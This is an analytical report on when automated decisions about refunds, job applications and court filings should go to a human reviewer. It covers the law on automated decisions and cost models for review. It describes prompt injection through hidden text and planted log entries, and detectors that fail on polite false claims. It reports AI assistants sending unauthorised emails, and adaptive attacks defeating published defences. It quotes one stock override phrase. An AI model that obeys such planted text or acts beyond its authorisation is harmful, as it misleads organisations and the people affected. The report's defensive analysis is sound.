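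A language model's stated confidence is rarely an accurate probability, so developers usually set the threshold by experiment. This is called selective prediction. They run the model on past claims with known answers, rank the claims by the model's score, and look for a score above which errors are rare enough. Coverage is the share of claims above that score, which the system decides alone, and selective risk is the error rate among them. A stricter threshold reduces coverage. It also reduces selective risk if wrong answers tend to score lower than right ones, even when the scores are not accurate probabilities.

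Unlike those two methods, learning to defer, which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed in 2018, considers what the reviewer is good at. The developer trains the system on past cases that include the model's answer, a person's answer and the correct answer. The system learns to refer a case when the person is likely to do better than the model by enough to justify asking. For example, if a clerk is good at judging photographs of damage but often gets date calculations wrong, the system would send her the doubtful photographs but not the date calculations, even ones the model was unsure of.

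All three methods work for honest mistakes, but they fail under manipulation because the model computes its score partly from text the outsider wrote. The table applies Chow's rule to three claims, with the same assumed costs as before.

| Claim | Model's estimate that it is valid | Expected cost of paying | Expected cost of refusing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest £80 lamp, blurred photo | 90% | £8.00 | £180 | Goes to the clerk |
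| £900 sofa, no planted text | 3% | £873 | £6 | Goes to the clerk |
| £900 sofa, planted log entry | 99.5% | £4.50 | £199 | Software pays |

The planted entry removes the only thing that lowered the model's confidence in the sofa claim, so that claim now looks safer than the honest lamp claim. The calculated expected loss from paying the sofa claim is £4.50, but the retailer will lose £900 while the clerk reviews the lamp claim.

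Over many claims, referring those with the lowest scores can be worse than choosing at random. Suppose ten of 1,000 claims are manipulated and the retailer refers the 50 with the lowest scores to a clerk. If all ten have high scores, the clerk sees none of them. If the retailer chose 50 claims at random instead, the clerk would see at least one manipulated claim about 40% of the time.

Better testing does not solve the problem, because a threshold that worked on past claims will work on future ones only if they are similar, and fraudsters have an incentive to write claims that are different. Learning to defer has a further weakness, since every undetected false claim is labeled as correct in its training data.

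Low-confidence decisions are still worth reviewing, because a clumsy injection might make the model less sure and because review also catches honest mistakes. High confidence should not exempt a claim from the other rules. The retailer could get a more trustworthy score from an ordinary statistical model that uses only facts the customer cannot write, such as the delivery date and refund history.

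### Alarms and requests that look ordinary

Hidden text is a fairly reliable sign of manipulation, as Zhang and colleagues found with CVs, but an outsider can instead write a polite request that contains a lie.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested detectors on requests of this kind. They generated 4,200 pairs of business emails to a user whose AI assistant could send replies. The emails in each pair differed in only one clause. In one, the sender claimed an authority that the user had not given, for example by saying that company policy had pre-authorised the assistant to send acknowledgements. In the other, the sender only mentioned that an automated reply would be fine. Neither email contained typical attack phrases such as "ignore all instructions".

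Two versions of Meta's detector, Prompt Guard, scored all 8,400 emails, some with a false claim and some without. AUROC measures how well each version told the two kinds apart. It is the probability that the detector gives a higher score to a random email with a false claim than to a random one without, so guessing gives 0.5. Prompt Guard got 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 got 0.59.

The test puts these detectors at a disadvantage, because their developers trained them to find injected commands and the test showed them only the email. The email can't show whether the assistant has permission, because that depends on what the user said. But a detector that reads only the refund claim also can't tell that the sofa customer invented the telephone call.

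Ordinary-looking requests can also get an assistant to act without authorisation. When the user had not authorised any replies, an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent one in under 1% of 150 test scenarios. After a second copy of the same model rewrote the emails to make a reply look appropriate, the assistant sent one in 96.7% of the scenarios. This copy had read the assistant's instructions and could try up to 45 times per scenario, which is more than a customer could normally do, but its first email succeeded 61% of the time. The same emails also worked on GPT-5.4 in 63% of cases and on Gemini 3 Pro in 93%.

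Stronger models may resist manipulation better, but Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give an argument that applies to a model of any strength. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and says that the department head has approved it. An honest employee and a fraudster could send the same words. The clerk who sees the same summary for an honest claim and a manipulated one has to treat them alike. Similarly, if the agent can't check the approval, it has to treat both emails alike, so it can stop more fraudsters only by turning away more honest employees.

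Their proof covers any two situations that look the same to the agent after it has made every check it can. It does not show that such pairs exist in every system. For example, an agent that can consult the department's approval records can tell the two emails apart. The researchers expect the problem to become more common as agents work with less supervision. That prediction is plausible, but it is not part of the proof.

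Referral helps only if the clerk can find out something the agent could not, for instance by phoning the department head. If she can't, her approval would add little, so the organisation should ask for better evidence or limit the amount.

Outsiders can also rewrite an attack until detectors no longer flag it. Willison describes *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 study in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences, including several detectors. Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero, but the researchers got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time by repeatedly adapting their attacks.

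David C points out that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed attempts may reveal it early. A retailer's software could refer to a person every later claim from a customer, address or bank account that has set off an alarm before, even if the new claim looks clean.

It also matters whether software sends whole messages or single actions for review. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave assistants 100 email threads in which a colleague made two requests. The user had authorised one, such as creating a ticket, but not the other, such as confirming a deal with an outside firm. None of the emails was deceptive. GPT-5.2 still sent the unauthorised message in 65% of the scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that outside messages needed approval, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped sending them, but GPT-5.2 still sent them in 12%. These results support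 the Five Eyes advice that designers should decide in advance which actions need approval. They also suggest that designers should enforce those decisions with ordinary code, since a written instruction did not stop every model.

### Drawing cases by lot

A small claim with a false statement about the damage, written in ordinary type, can pass all the rules described so far. Reviewing a random sample of claims will occasionally catch one. If ordinary code picks 5% of all claims for review before payment, the customer cannot influence the selection, but 95% of his claims still go through without this review.

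The random draw is more useful for measurement, because it can show what the other rules miss. Suppose clerks examine 300 randomly chosen claims that the software would otherwise have paid, and find no bad ones. If clerks recognised every bad claim, the retailer could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such claims are bad. If they recognise only 40%, about the rate at which programmers fixed silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, that limit rises to 2.5%.

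Random review also makes thresholds harder to exploit. A fraudster who learns that the retailer checks everything above £500 can claim £490 to avoid review. If the retailer also randomly checks one in five claims between £200 and £500, and one in fifty below £200, any claim he makes could be reviewed.

### A CV, a refund and a court filing

The table shows which rules would send a manipulated document to a person before the decision takes effect. The CV has an invisible list of skills, the sofa claim has the planted log entry in white type, and the petition, from Parauapebas, has the hidden instruction to an AI reader.

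| Rule | CV | £900 sofa claim | Petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | No, if the employer treats each CV as minor | Yes, above £500 | Yes |
| Reversibility | Only at the job offer | Only if the retailer treats payments as final | Yes, before a ruling |
| Taint | Yes, with every other CV | Yes, with every other claim | Yes, with every other filing |
| Low confidence | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
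| Hidden-text alarm | Probably | Probably | Yes, Galileu flagged it |
| 5% random draw | 5% chance | 5% chance | 5% chance |

In hiring, a manipulated CV can cause another applicant to be rejected, but the CV itself is usually among those the model shortlisted. Suppose a model shortlists ten of 200 applicants, and one of them got there by listing skills in hidden text, pushing another applicant down to eleventh. A recruiter could review all 190 rejections without finding any trace of the manipulation. Checking the ten shortlisted CVs is much less work, and removing the manipulated one moves the eleventh applicant onto the shortlist.

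The employer should therefore have a person check the shortlist, with any hidden text visible, before it sends invitations. The recruiter should also read the few CVs just below the cut-off, where a small scoring error can change the outcome. Reviewing a random sample of the other rejections would reveal mistakes not caused by manipulation, such as misreading an unusual layout. These checks may not meet the employer's legal duties to rejected candidates, which may require a person's involvement even when nobody has manipulated anything.

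For refunds, the retailer can combine several rules because it holds many of the relevant facts. It can refund the lamp at once, since the amount is small and its own records contain the dates that decide the claim. The sofa claim goes to a clerk because of the price. It would go to her even at £90, because the customer's attachment is the only evidence of when the problem was reported. A customer who buys a £90 lamp and falsely says within thirty days that it arrived broken will usually get his money back, but the running total limits how often he can do this under one name.

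Courts have the least room for automation. Both sides write to win, and the amount in dispute is a poor guide to the stakes, since someone can lose their home over a small debt. Some rulings are hard to undo once the time for an appeal has passed.

Courts can use the principle that David C passes on to divide these decisions. Software can register a document, assign a case number and confirm receipt based on what a litigant sent, because litigants may submit documents. A model that has read the filing should not settle whether the claim is admissible or how strong it is, because the litigant may not decide those questions. Sorting can matter as much as ruling, since a model that labels an urgent motion as routine delays it, and one that marks a filing as late may end the case. A court clerk should check those labels against the court's own calendar and the document itself before they take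 effect.

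## When does the law require a person to decide?

The routing rules described so far protect the organisation that runs the model, whereas laws on automated decisions mainly protect the person affected, such as an applicant whom a model rejected. These laws apply whether or not anyone has manipulated the input, so an employer may have to assign a person to decisions that its security staff would leave to software.

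### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, separates this into three conditions: there is a decision about an individual, automated processing alone produces it, and its effects are legal or similarly significant.

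A legal effect changes a person's rights or status, as when an authority refuses a benefit. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples of similarly significant effects: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and recruitment by software without human intervention. An employer that rejects a CV because of a model's score therefore falls under Article 22. The retailer that refunds an £80 lamp almost certainly doesn't, and the refund for the £900 sofa is a doubtful case.

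Article 22 allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when a law authorises them, or when the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

It is less obvious who decides when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time.

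The judges worried about a gap in protection. The bank could not explain a score it had not calculated, and the agency could explain it but would say it had decided nothing. The same gap exists in hiring, where an employer may buy scores from a software company and invite only applicants above a cut-off. After SCHUFA, the law may treat the software company as the decision-maker, even if a recruiter sends the rejection. The judgment sets no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. If recruiters follow recommendations as closely as the participants did in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, an employer would struggle to show that the score did not determine the outcome.

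Breaches can be expensive. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, links an €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22.

The EU is also revising the GDPR. The Council of the EU announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed a negotiating position (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* lists changes in areas such as pseudonymised data, scientific research and cookies. Talks with the European Parliament will start only once the Parliament has agreed its own position, and Article 22 applies as it stands until the two sides pass a law.

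### When a person's involvement counts

Regulators have advised that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "confirm" on every decision. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) summarises advice from EU regulators and the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, that a reviewer must check the system's recommendation and not "routinely" apply it. SCL's *Fully automated AI decision-making systems* (2019) reports that when somebody asks for human intervention after a decision, the EU regulators expect the reviewer to have the authority and capability to change it.

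The most detailed current test is in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from 31 March on automated decision-making (ADM). The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where she can still affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
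- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The last criterion matters most when someone has manipulated the input. In the sofa claim, that data included the service log entry in white text, so the criterion, taken literally, requires the review screen to show the extracted text as well as the page. This reading is untested, since the ICO probably had credit histories and attendance records in mind, not hidden text.

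The ICO applies these criteria to each decision, so occasional spot checks do not count. Reviewing a random 5% of decisions does not change the legal status of the other 95%, which still have no meaningful human involvement. Likewise, if a rule routes some cases to a clerk, those cases may fall outside the scope of the law, but the software decides the rest alone. The organisation owes the people affected by those automated decisions the full set of legal safeguards.

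Many employers seem not to meet the legal requirements for human involvement. SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* reports that the ICO found many employers who automate recruitment are probably relying on solely automated decisions. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also mentions evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

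### The United Kingdom since February 2026

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, then loosened its rules on automated decisions with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new provisions took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

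Article 22A of the UK GDPR defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Article 22C allows significant decisions of this kind if the organisation tells the person affected about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Ministers can make regulations specifying which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

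Article 22B keeps something close to the old ban for sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnic origin or trade union membership. A solely automated decision that rests even partly on such data needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest combined with a contract or legal authority. Employers could trigger this rule unexpectedly, because applicants choose what to put in their CVs. If an applicant mentions a disability and the model uses that information, her rejection falls under the stricter rule.

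UK law therefore seldom requires a person to decide first, but it usually requires one to be available afterwards. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) distinguishes human involvement, which comes before a decision takes effect, from human intervention, which the affected person has to request. The reviewer needs all the facts the system used and must also consider any new evidence from the person. The organisation has a month to respond, and can take two more months if the request is complex.

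The draft guidance also excludes software that applies a rule a person has already set, such as refusing a type of payment card. Ordinary code that checks a delivery date against a retailer's thirty-day limit does much the same thing. A model that weighs a customer's explanation is evaluating her claim, which looks much more like a decision in the ICO's sense.

The guidance was still a draft in late 2026. The consultation closed in May, and the ICO planned at that time to publish a final version in the winter. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed it among forthcoming work. A statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*.

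### California and Colorado

Rules from California's privacy agency, the CPPA, cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making when a business uses it to make a significant decision about a consumer. Significant decisions include those about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, but not a shop's refunds. The business must notify people before using the technology, let them opt out and explain the decision on request. It need not offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision.

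None of these duties applies if a person is involved. The regulation's definition of involvement, quoted in Faegre Drinker (2025), requires the reviewer to know how to interpret the output and to review and analyse it. Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* adds that the reviewer must consider other relevant information and have the authority to make or change the decision. These conditions closely resemble the ICO's. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but according to Loeb & Loeb's *California's ADMT Regulations* (2025), businesses that already use such systems have until 1 January 2027 to comply with this part.

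In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law on "high-risk" AI, and on 14 May 2026 its governor signed a narrower replacement, SB 26-189. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the new law applies when automated technology "materially influences" a consequential decision. This test seems wider than California's, because a model's score may influence a recruiter even if she reads every CV.

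The Colorado law creates weaker rights, though. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* reports that people can correct inaccurate data and, in some cases, obtain human review, but only after a decision goes against them. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, complains that many likely users of the technology are exempt. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* notes that he must usually give a business 60 days to fix a violation first. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but when the governor signed it, Elon Musk's xAI had a lawsuit pending that could delay it.

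### The EU's AI Act

Unlike the laws above, which apply to decisions about a person, the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" AI systems and puts duties on the companies that build and use them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, creditworthiness, life and health insurance and the administration of justice among the areas covered, but not furniture refunds.

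Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, spot anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it. If a system identifies people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features, the article generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. It requires no such confirmation for a hiring score, so an employer could satisfy Article 14 without having a person approve each rejection.

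Awareness may not be enough. In the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, the model's advice swayed professionals despite a warning. Article 14 does not require the provider to show that overseers catch any particular share of errors.

Article 15 deals with manipulation more directly than any other part of these laws. It requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Providers must guard, where appropriate, against attacks such as inputs designed to make the model err. A CV containing an instruction to give it a top score seems to qualify, although an applicant is not quite an outsider to a system that invites him to submit a document. A list of skills hidden in invisible text is a harder case, because resisting false claims is not obviously a matter of cybersecurity.

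Neither article binds employers or insurers yet. The EU had planned to apply the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, 2026/1744, came into force a week before that date and postponed them. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates, says in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that Brussels has only given itself more time.

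According to Legal 500, a high-risk system already on the market before the rules take effect for it is covered only if its design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities are treated differently. An employer could therefore still be using a 2026 CV screener in 2029 without the provider ever having to meet Article 15. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that once the rules apply, companies that use high-risk systems will have to assign competent people to oversee them.

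### The approvals nobody contests

Most of these laws also cover favourable decisions. The ICO's examples of legal effects include both approving and refusing a benefit or licence, and California's definition covers both providing and denying a service. In practice, a person seldom looks at an approval, because the safeguards depend on somebody objecting.

| Law | Does it cover approvals? | What brings in a person |
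|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, if the effect is significant | A request from the person affected, when an exception allows automation |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Yes, if the effect is significant | A request from the person affected |
| California's regulations | Yes, for listed services | An opt-out, or an appeal |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Human review only after an adverse decision | A request, in some cases |
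| AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, for high-risk systems | The overseer's own monitoring |

A cautious legal department might automate approvals and send every refusal to a person. This removes most of the legal risk, because rejected customers are the ones who complain. It also helps fraudsters, because no one reviews the manipulated claims that the model approves. Suppose an insurer's model approves 900 of 1,000 claims and refuses 100. Ten claims are manipulated, and eight of those fool the model. Staff who review all the refusals see the two failed attempts, but the insurer pays the other eight claims. If the same staff checked 100 random approvals instead, they would see on average about one of the eight, and honest customers whose claims were refused would lose their review. The insurer needs both kinds of review, but the law gives it a strong reason to fund only the review of refusals.

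A job applicant who loses her place on a shortlist because of another applicant's manipulated CV can ask a UK employer for human intervention. This would help her only if the reviewer also checked the shortlisted applicants' CVs for manipulation, and the employer cannot normally show her those CVs. The ICO tells reviewers to consider the relevant data the system used. In a ranking, that arguably includes the other CVs, but the ICO does not say so in its guidance.

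Some safeguards also help manipulators. An organisation must tell a refused claimant which factors counted against him, which helps honest claimants correct their claims but also shows dishonest ones what to plant next time. The right to make representations also lets a claimant submit more untrusted input.

The ICO has begun to connect automated decision-making with malicious input. Its *What is ADM?* (2026) has an explicitly non-exhaustive list of risks, which covers opacity, discrimination, errors and vulnerable people but does not mention people who manipulate the input. In October, however, the regulator asked for evidence about AI agents and warned that "malicious instructions" could spread across connected systems. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the regulator cites human approval of high-risk actions as one emerging control. Data protection law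 covers personal information, so it applies much more clearly to an agent tricked into leaking customer records than to a model tricked into paying for a sofa.

### Does a duty to have a reviewer do harm?

Ben Green, a scholar of government algorithms, thinks such mandates can make things worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He found that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect, and the experiments on reviewers described earlier largely support this finding. He also argued that the policies do harm by making it seem acceptable to use faulty systems. An agency can answer any criticism of its algorithm by pointing to the employee who makes the final decision, and it can blame that employee when something goes wrong.

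Green argues that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify doing so and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the public should have a chance to review both.

Defenders of the mandates can reply that their purpose is to assign responsibility, regardless of how many errors reviewers catch. Without a named reviewer, a rejected applicant may find nobody who can hear her objection or change the outcome. The reviewer's signature also leaves a record that a court or regulator can examine. The laws described here also partly address Green's worry about blame, since the GDPR places its duties on the organisation, not on its clerk.

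That reply works for refusals, where someone holds the organisation responsible, but less well for a manipulated approval, which nobody contests. It also doesn't answer Green's point about legitimacy, which the design of these laws strengthens. In the UK and California, the rules on automated decisions don't apply when a human is meaningfully involved, so the applicant loses the specific rights to an explanation and an appeal that she would have had if software had made the decision. If the reviewer rarely changes anything, she loses those rights and gains very little.

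Regulators try to prevent this by setting tests for meaningful human involvement, which cover the reviewer's authority, training and access to information. An organisation can document all of these without knowing whether the reviewer stops bad decisions. An employer or insurer could find out by planting known bad cases in its reviewers' queue, and regulators could ask for the results before accepting that a decision was not solely automated. In its draft, the ICO tells organisations to record how a person took part in each decision, but does not tell them to measure how many errors that person catches.

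## When is human review worth its cost?

The law doesn't require a reviewer for most refunds, so the retailer can compare what she saves with what she costs. The cost is her time plus whatever the retailer would have gained by letting the decision take effect without her. Researchers have measured some of those gains.

### What automation gains

The largest experiment was in hiring. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardised test. Applicants assigned to the AI received a job offer 9.73% of the time, compared with 8.70% for those assigned to a person. They were also 17% more likely to start a job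 and still hold it after a month. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

The AI interviewed people sooner, but recruiters then took longer to decide. Among successful applicants in the remote process, the median time from interview to offer was 6.69 days after an AI interview and 2.58 days after a human one. The time from application to first day at work was 22 days with the AI and 19 without it, though the difference could be due to chance. Recruiters who had conducted the interview already knew the applicant, which may be why they decided faster.

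The savings per interview were small because recruiters' wages were low. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview costs about $2.48 in a low-wage market and an AI interview between $1.30 and $3.03. With a $10,000 set-up fee, the AI would pay for itself after 8,475 interviews at the lowest estimate and never at the highest. In a high-wage market, where they estimate that a human interview costs $6.37, the AI would break even after 1,972 interviews at the lowest estimate. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of the field, warns that the experiment covers one provider, one labour market and one type of job. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment company, PSG Global Solutions, after the study ended.

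A trial in Colorado found no measurable gain from an AI tool that drafted follow-up questions for unemployment claimants and employers. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) had eight of the state's claims officers work through past claims, with the tool in some weeks and without it in others. The tool saved an average of four seconds per claim, which was not statistically significant. Quality reviewers who did not know which drafts had involved the tool saw no improvement. All eight officers still called the tool useful, and half believed it saved them time.

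All eight also said they needed to edit the drafts. On complicated claims, editing took about as much time as the drafts saved. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues more generally that when people review every answer, automation is worthwhile only if checking an answer takes much less work than producing one. A clerk can check an invoice number in seconds, but checking a decision about whether someone had good reason to quit a job takes nearly as long as making it.

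Companies that sell AI products report larger gains. In *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Zefr, which checks online videos for advertisers, compared professional reviewers with AI models on 1,500 videos. The reviewers cost $974 and found 97% of the unsuitable videos, and 98% of their flags were correct. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, one of the cheapest models, cost $28 and found 95% of the unsuitable videos, but only 87% of its flags were correct. Those figures imply about 160 mistakes by the model and 40 by the reviewers, so the reviewers cost about $8 more for each mistake they avoided. They are worth that cost to an advertiser who loses more than $8 from a typical mistake. The study probably overstates the reviewers' advantage, because a senior colleague judged their accuracy, and newer models would narrow the gap.

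Anthropic's figure of 25% more code changes also comes from a seller. It compares business customers who adopted auto mode with those who did not, and keen adopters may have produced more code anyway. It does not measure the value of the changes.

### The basic rule

Reviewing a claim prevents a loss only if three things happen. Somebody has manipulated the claim, the manipulation has worked on the model, and the reviewer notices. Let *a* be the chance that a claim is manipulated, *s* the chance that a manipulation works, *h* the catch rate, *L* the loss from paying a false claim and *c* the cost of a review. The expected saving is the loss multiplied by the three chances, so review pays when

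*a* × *s* × *h* × *L* > *c*

or, put another way, when the loss exceeds *c* / (*a* × *s* × *h*).

Suppose the retailer estimates that 1% of claims are manipulated, about the rate of hidden text in CVs, and that 30% of manipulations work. A review takes five minutes of a clerk's time at $48 an hour, or $4. These figures are invented, but five minutes is realistic. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) cites a US state where experienced caseworkers checked the income details of a food assistance case in under five minutes. A broader check took about seven and a half minutes.

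The table uses two catch rates: 60%, about what Yan's participants achieved, and 13.6%, the rate of Anthropic's testers.

| Claim | Chance of manipulation | Catch rate | Review pays when the loss exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 1% | 60% | about $2,200 |
| No alarm | 1% | 13.6% | about $9,800 |
| Hidden-text alarm | 50% | 60% | about $44 |
| Hidden-text alarm | 50% | 13.6% | about $200 |

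Under this rule, a $900 sofa claim with no alarm isn't worth reviewing, even by the better reviewer, because the review costs $4 and saves an expected $1.62. With an alarm, the same review saves an expected $81. The alarm makes a review fifty times as valuable, compared with about four times for replacing the poor reviewer with the better one. The assumption that 50% of alarms are correct is cautious for CVs, since about 86% of the flags from Zhang and colleagues' hybrid detector were correct.

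The success rate *s* varies even more than the catch rate. In experiments by Baxi and colleagues, a planted sentence improved a CV's ranking between about 7% and 93% of the time, depending on the model, the wording and the strength of the other candidates. If refund claims varied as much, the $2,200 threshold could range from about $700 to $9,500. A stronger model lowers *s*, which makes each review less valuable. If only 2% of manipulations worked, an unflagged claim would have to be worth about $33,000 to justify the clerk's five minutes.

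The saving from a review is proportional to the reviewer's catch rate, so a low catch rate can also mean that review isn't worth its cost, even when the decision is very likely wrong. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, studied which content moderation decisions to send to people. They set the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of an uncaught error and assumed that reviewers catch every error they see. At that ratio, a review by someone who catches 60% of errors would cost more than it saves, even if the decision were certain to be wrong.

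The savings that Bachar and colleagues report are too large because their formula counts each caught error twice. It leaves out the loss from the error, then subtracts that loss again from the cost of review. By this formula, the cost with GPT-4o-mini fell from $127 with no review to $38 when software sent 148 of about 900 decisions to people. The reported figures imply that about 100 of those 148 decisions were wrong. Counting each caught error once gives a total of about $122, a saving of only 4%. A simpler rule based on the model's own probabilities sent 339 decisions to people and cost $138 even by the original formula, more than having no review.

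Telling the reviewer where to look may be cheaper than reviewing more cases. Chohlas-Wood simulated two ways of checking food assistance cases before payment. In the first, a statistical model picked risky cases and the reviewer searched them. In the second, an AI system also flagged specific discrepancies, such as a wage that differed from the payslip. The first method cost about seven times as much as the second.

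The result depends on the assumptions. If a flag takes five minutes to check, is right 80% of the time, and leads to a correction in 80% of the cases where it is right, each corrected error takes about eight minutes of review. If searching one part of a case takes ten minutes and finds an existing error half the time, and one in ten of the parts searched contains an error, each correction takes 200 minutes. Chohlas-Wood says that AI's ability to find such errors remains largely unproven, and assumes that it can't flag income the applicant never mentioned.

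### Honest customers and waiting time

The basic rule treats review only as a way of catching manipulation. A clerk also corrects some honest mistakes by the model, wrongly refuses some honest customers, and makes everybody in the queue wait. With these effects, review pays when

*ashL* + *egM* > *c* + *wR* + *D*

Here *e* is the chance that the model wrongly decides an honest claim, *g* the share of those mistakes that the clerk corrects, and *M* the loss from each mistake. On the other side, *w* is the chance that the clerk wrongly refuses an honest claim, *R* the cost of a wrongful refusal, and *D* the cost of the delay.

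Suppose the model gets 2% of honest claims wrong, the clerk corrects 60% of those mistakes, and each mistake would have cost $200 in complaints and lost business. These corrections save $2.40 per review, more than the $1.62 the clerk saves by catching manipulated sofa claims. But if she also wrongly refuses 1% of honest customers, at $200 each, and the delay costs 50 cents per review, those costs come to about $2.50 and almost cancel the savings from corrections. Review is then worth its cost for claims above about $2,300.

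They stop cancelling if the clerk is too suspicious. If she wrongly refuses 10% of honest claims, the rate at which the experts in *EduPanel* objected to correct ratings, those refusals cost $20 per review, five times her wages. Review is then worth its cost only above about $12,300. The retailer can avoid most of this cost by having her ask doubtful customers for a photograph or offer to collect the item before she refuses, since a question harms an honest customer much less than a refusal.

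*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) accounts for reviewers' missed bad cases and false alarms in its rule for sending cases to people. It shows that a single confidence threshold isn't enough when these two errors cost different amounts. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) offers the test that review pays only if it lowers the chance of an error by more than *c* / *L*, where *c* is the cost of a review and *L* is the cost of an error. If software misreads 2% of invoice amounts and 1.5% are still wrong after a $4 review, the review has removed half a percentage point of error, so it pays only when a mistake costs more than $800. If reviewers introduce as many errors as they remove, review never pays. The simple form of Chow's rule misses this because it assumes the reviewer is always right.

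The cost of delay rises sharply as the clerk gets busier. In the simplest queueing model, where claims arrive at random and reviews vary in length, the average wait before a review begins is

review time × *u* / (1 − *u*)

where *u* is the share of her time that the clerk spends reviewing. With five-minute reviews, a customer waits 20 minutes on average if she is busy 80% of the time and 95 minutes if she is busy 95% of the time. Sending her about a fifth more claims therefore makes everyone wait nearly five times as long. The 50 cents for delay holds only at one workload.

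### Fraudsters who know the threshold

A retailer that reviews only unflagged claims above $2,200 is assuming that 1% of claims are manipulated at every size. Once fraudsters learn the threshold, they will claim $2,100. If 10% of the claims just below the threshold become fraudulent, review at that rate is worth its cost for claims above about $220. The retailer's calculation was wrong because using the threshold changed which claims were fraudulent. If the retailer lowers the threshold, fraudsters will lower their claims too.

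Random review below the threshold leaves the fraudster no safe amount, and the share of claims it has to cover depends on what he stands to gain and lose. Suppose a manipulated claim would bring him the same *L* that the retailer loses, and that he pays a penalty *F* if a clerk catches him. If the retailer reviews a random share *q* of claims, the chance that a clerk catches him is *qh*, and otherwise he expects to gain *sL*. Cheating stops being worthwhile when

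(1 − *qh*) × *sL* = *qh* × *F*

which gives a review share of

*q* = *sL* / (*h* × (*sL* + *F*))

For a $200 claim, a 30% success rate and a penalty of $1,000, the retailer needs to review about 9% of claims if clerks catch 60% of the manipulated ones, and about 42% if they catch 13.6% of them. Larger claims need more review because the fraudster stands to gain more.

| Claim | Review share needed at 60% catch rate | Review share needed at 13.6% catch rate |
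|---|---|---|
| $50 | 2.5% | 11% |
| $200 | 9% | 42% |
| $1,000 | 38% | Impossible |
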